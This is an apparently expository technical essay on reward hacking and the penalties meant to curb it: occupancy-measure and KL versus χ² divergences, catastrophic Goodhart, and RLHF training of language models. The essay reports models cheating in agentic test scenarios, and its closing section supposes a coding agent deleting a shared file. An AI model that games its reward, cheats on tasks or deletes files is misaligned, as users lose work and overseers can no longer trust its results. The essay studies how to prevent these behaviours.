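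Suppose a robot under its base policy carries full cups across a carpet 1% of the time and empty cups 19% of the time. A new policy always fills the cups, so the shares become 20% and zero. The true √χ² is 1.95, but a discriminator whose input includes the robot's movements and not the contents of the cups detects no difference.

Ignoring details can reduce the measured divergence but never increase it. This is harmless if neither the proxy nor the true reward depends on the missing details, because the proof of the lower bound then works for the remaining features alone. *Correlated Proxies* uses this to justify penalties that ignore actions. But the designer has to know what the true reward depends on to choose the features, and a designer who knew that would already have avoided many bad proxies.

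Estimation is much easier when the true reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because a policy's worst-case return then depends on its occupancy measure only through the average of each feature. Estimating these averages doesn't require a discriminator, and the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes only four times as much data.

The difficulty then moves to the features. The linear version of the worst-case method has to invert a matrix that records how the features vary together under the base policy, which takes memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³ for d features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* warns against the usual shortcut of discarding combinations of features that hardly vary, because those combinations can determine the worst-case reward. They are also a natural place for a hack. The paper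 doesn't test the linear version on glucose, because choosing among the simulator's many health measures takes medical knowledge.

### Where occupancy matching is on firmer ground

Researchers had used neural networks to compare occupancy measures for years before anyone applied such comparisons to reward hacking. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent to match an expert's occupancy measure. ORPO takes its discriminator from this line of work.

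Milosevic and Scherf express GAIL's goal as a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's. They write it as a maximisation, but an imitator has to minimise the divergence. That minimisation is convex in Ω but, as usual, stops being convex once a network represents the policy.

Errors in the estimated ratios are less of a problem for imitation than for hack prevention. As the agent improves, the ratios move towards 1, where the discriminator is most accurate. Errors in large ratios also matter much less, because GAIL's divergence is bounded. Its slope is almost the same for a ratio of 5,000 as for a ratio of 10,000, while the slope of χ² doubles. GAIL therefore shows that networks can compare occupancy measures well enough to guide training, but not that they can measure the large ratios that the χ² guarantee depends on.

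Another approach is to learn the successor representation M directly. M satisfies an equation like Bellman's, in which the expected visits from one pair equal the current visit plus γ times the expected visits from the next pair. A network can therefore learn M from single steps rather than whole runs, as it learns a value function. Multiplying M by any reward function gives the current policy's value under that reward, so a designer could check one policy against many possible true rewards.

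In large environments, researchers usually replace the full list of visits with the expected discounted totals of a few features. These totals, called successor features, determine a policy's expected return only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

### Which results carry over?

The lower bound from *Correlated Proxies* carries over best to neural networks, because its proof compares only two occupancy measures. The proof holds whether a table or a network produced them, and whether or not training found an optimum. Results that rely on moving freely through Ω carry over less reliably.

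| Result | Status for neural networks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return is linear in μ | Theorem | Nothing further |
| The χ² penalty bounds the loss of true return | Theorem | The exact χ² and a correct r |
| Every non-trivial, inequivalent proxy is hackable | Theorem for rich networks | The policies must include a small ball |
| Multipliers leave no duality gap | Approximate theorem for rich networks | The network must approximate every policy closely |
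| Convex objectives have no false optima | Heuristic | Hidden convexity, which nobody can usually verify |
| Training follows steepest ascent through Ω | Heuristic | The training rule and the starting policy |
| The estimated penalty prevents hacking | Heuristic | The discriminator's accuracy at large ratios |
| Every point of Ω gives a usable policy | Fails for restricted networks | – |
| A linear programme finds the best policy | Out of reach in large environments | – |

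## Does the distinction matter for language models?

Training a discriminator to estimate density ratios is slow, and its estimates are least accurate for the largest ratios. Developers of language models can often avoid training one because they can compute the probability of every token directly from the two networks. RLHF already penalises the KL divergence between those probabilities, and *Correlated Proxies* proves that, for ordinary text generation, this is the same as penalising the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The equality can fail for agents that act on files and other systems.

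### Writing as a walk through a tree

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the MDP for this process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is an action. The environment appends the chosen token to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

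Most implementations of the KL penalty use a simpler description, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. The occupancy measure of prompt s and reply a is then ρ(s)π(a|s), where ρ(s) is the prompt's frequency. The base policy b gets the same prompts, so ρ(s) cancels from the density ratio, leaving π(a|s)/b(a|s). Occupancy and action divergences are therefore equal for KL, χ² and every other f-divergence.

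The token-by-token version needs one more fact, which is that exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The occupancy measure of a text s_t followed by token a_t is thus a single product:

μ_π(s_t,a_t) = (1−γ) γ^t ρ(s_0) π(a_0|s_0) π(a_1|s_1) ⋯ π(a_t|s_t).

Dividing by the same product for b cancels everything except the token probabilities, so the log of the density ratio is a sum of one term per token. The KL divergence is the average of this sum under μ_π. Token i appears in the sum at step i and at every later step, and those steps have a total weight of (1−γ)(γ^i + γ^(i+1) + …) = γ^i. Therefore

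KL(μ_π, μ_b) = Σ_i γ^i E[KL(π(·|s_i), b(·|s_i))].

The right-hand side sums the divergences over the reply instead of averaging them. This explains most of the gap in the vase world, where raising the chance of breakage from 0.01 to 0.1 gave a KL divergence of 0.08 over action probabilities and 0.61 over occupancy measures. The 0.08 was an average over discounted time, and the corresponding sum is ten times larger, or 0.76. The sum exceeds 0.61 because state B does not record which trip broke the vase, and merging different histories into one state can only lower a divergence. If the state included a log of every trip, the divergence over occupancy measures would also be 0.76.

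A developer who divides the KL penalty by the length of the reply therefore loses the equality. Adding up χ² divergences token by token also loses it, because density ratios multiply along a reply and χ² averages the ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. If each of 100 tokens has a χ² divergence of 0.05 regardless of the preceding tokens, the sum is 5, but the divergence between whole replies is about 130. To use the χ² bound, the developer has to treat the whole reply as one action.

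### The case for χ²

For single replies, the occupancy view adds nothing to the usual KL penalty, and the remaining question is which divergence to use. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak. They study offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of replies. They conclude that overoptimisation occurs because existing algorithms use these data poorly, not because the data contain too little information to prevent it.

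Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a policy maximises expected reward minus λ times a divergence from the base policy, a reply's reward equals λ times the slope of the divergence at the reply's density ratio L, plus a constant for the prompt. For KL, the slope is log L, up to a constant. DPO assumes that the probability of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the constants cancel and DPO can replace each reward with λ log L.

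χ² preference optimisation replaces log L with L + log L, which is the slope of half the χ² divergence plus the KL divergence. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can drive a reply's probability to exactly zero, and the substitution then breaks down.

This one-line change has a large effect on rare replies. Suppose the base policy gives some reply one time in a million, and the learned reward for it is 10λ higher than for typical replies. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy makes that reply about 22,000 times as likely, so it appears in 2% of answers. With the mixed penalty and the same λ, the reply becomes only about 9 times as likely. That prevents most of the damage if the high reward is a mistake, but it also keeps the reply rare if the high reward is correct.

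The theoretical guarantee is about how much data training requires. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base policy covers another policy with a coverage number, the average of L under that other policy, which equals 1 + χ². A policy that at most doubles the probability of any reply has a coverage number of at most 2, while one that always gives a reply with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy has a coverage number of a million. With χ² regularisation, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows with that policy's own coverage number. For standard methods, it typically grows with the largest coverage number among all candidate policies, including ones nobody wants to match.

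The guarantee depends on DPO's assumption that people's preferences follow from a single reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the guarantee if preferences can violate this assumption, for example by being cyclic. Their theorem also doesn't protect against a bias that all the raters share, because the true reward in it is whatever the raters' choices reflect.

Later work uses χ² for similar reasons. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the inequality

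|E_π[f]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) √(E_b[f²]).

If f is the reward model's error, the inequality limits the average error on the new policy's replies. For example, if the root-mean-square error on the base policy's replies is 0.1 and the χ² divergence is 99, the average error on the new policy's replies is at most 1.

### When a small KL divergence permits a huge error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue against relying on KL divergence. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the base policy. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

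The policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally gives a reply with an enormous proxy reward. For example, suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. This adds about 15 to the average proxy reward in every row of the table.

| Threshold t | Probability under base policy | Probability under new policy | KL | √χ² |
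|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10^−1 | 1.06 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 10^−3 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 10^−5 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

If true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base policy can hardly differ from it in average true value, so all of this proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although true value ends up no better than the base policy's, not necessarily worse. They point out that the weakness comes from KL divergence itself, so it applies equally to KL divergence between occupancy measures.

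The χ² divergence rules out the policies in the table, but it bounds the change in average error only if the error has a finite variance under the base policy. If the tail probability were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and raising the probability to 10/t at a threshold of a million would give a χ² divergence of only 0.1. A cap on the density ratio, as in a quantilizer, would still bound the change, because it needs only a finite average error.

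Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study errors between these extremes, with tails heavier than exponential but thin enough that every power of the error has a finite average. They use Rényi divergences, where order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²) and the infinite order is the log of the largest density ratio. They prove that limiting a divergence of order above 1 keeps expected reward finite. In their experiments, the proxy agreed better with a stronger reward model under higher orders than under KL. Some experiments deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed, and others attacked the reward model with token sequences.

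### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for sequences whose scores from the larger model were too high. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences.

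Light tails are reassuring only if error is independent of true value. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's probability by e^(V/λ) e^(X/λ), where V is true value and X is error. If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the average of V. If V is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by 1/λ, so weakening the penalty (lowering λ) increases average true value.

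But Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has a standard deviation of 2 for replies with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The reward model is then unbiased at every level of quality and has light tails, yet almost all replies with extreme scores are mediocre and have large errors. The paper says that average true value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, but either way it stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why other researchers saw true quality fall even though reward models appear light-tailed.

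In the comments on the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one commenter objected that a policy can usually learn an extreme reply only if the reply comes up in training, where its reward would stand out. The post's author conceded that such a policy would be difficult but not impossible to detect from its actions, but still worried about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. Another commenter concluded that without independence we can predict almost nothing. That is fair as a comment on the theorems, but a developer who has checked the reward model on high-scoring replies knows more than the theorems assume.

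Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe in the theorem and is simpler than changing the divergence, but it is a poor fit when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, receives the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both are beyond the clipping limit. Another option is to replace the divergence penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large training gradients instead, which worked better than a tuned KL penalty in most of its RLHF tests. With the strongest reward model, keeping the KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference policy worked slightly better than penalising gradients.

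### Agents with tools

Reward hacking is now easy to observe in agents that run commands and edit files. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures compare finished models, so we can't tell from them which training penalty would lower the rate.

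*Correlated Proxies* predicts that action and occupancy penalties will stop being equivalent as developers train models on long conversations and tool use. Its token-by-token proof of equivalence requires a deterministic environment, but a search engine or a flaky software test responds unpredictably. The proof also requires that each state be reachable by only one route, but many different commands can leave a computer in the same state.

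Neither difference matters if the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned. Only one sequence of actions and responses leads to each transcript. Given the same history and action, a tool's response has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels from the density ratio just as the prompt does. The KL equality therefore holds with any amount of randomness. It fails when the state describes the computer's condition but omits how the agent got there.

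Suppose a coding agent works for 50 turns. On each turn that a shared file still exists, the base policy deletes it with probability 0.001 and a new policy with probability 0.01. Nobody restores the file, so the chance that it is gone at the end rises from 5% to 39%. The KL divergence between the two final outcomes is 0.55. A penalty that sums the divergences between action probabilities comes to 0.56, which is almost the same. If the penalty were averaged over the 50 turns instead, it would be only 0.011.

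The summed penalty has a different weakness because it also counts harmless changes of wording. If the new policy writes its commands and comments slightly differently, at a KL divergence of 0.01 per token, a run of 10,000 tokens adds 100 to the total. A penalty weak enough to allow these changes will hardly discourage the deletion, which adds 0.56. A penalty on the condition of the files would count the deletion but not the changes of wording.

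### What would the state be?

| State | Harmless rewording | Deleted file | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Raises the divergence | Raises it | Same as the summed action penalty for KL |
| Contents of every file and system | Usually no effect | Raises it | Exact states almost never repeat, and some systems are out of view |
| A short list of features, such as which files exist and who can read them | No effect | Raises it if the list includes the file | Someone has to choose the features |

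With full transcripts, a developer can calculate the density ratio exactly by multiplying token probabilities, so no discriminator is needed. The other two choices have the same estimation problems as large environments. They also require many runs of the base policy, and each run may take hours and affect systems that are hard to reset.

*Correlated Proxies* and the later work on the worst-case method both used single replies in their language-model experiments, so neither estimated an agent's occupancy of files or systems.

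Even with perfect estimates, the penalty could block the improvement that training is meant to produce. Suppose the base agent completes its task in 1% of runs and training could raise that to 50%. If the state records whether the task is complete, this improvement alone gives a √χ² of 4.9, three times the 1.6 from the file deletions. Leaving completion out of the state would remove this penalty, but the bound on true return would no longer apply, because both rewards depend on completion. The base agent therefore has to be fairly good at the task already, which is a demanding requirement when training is meant to teach it something new.
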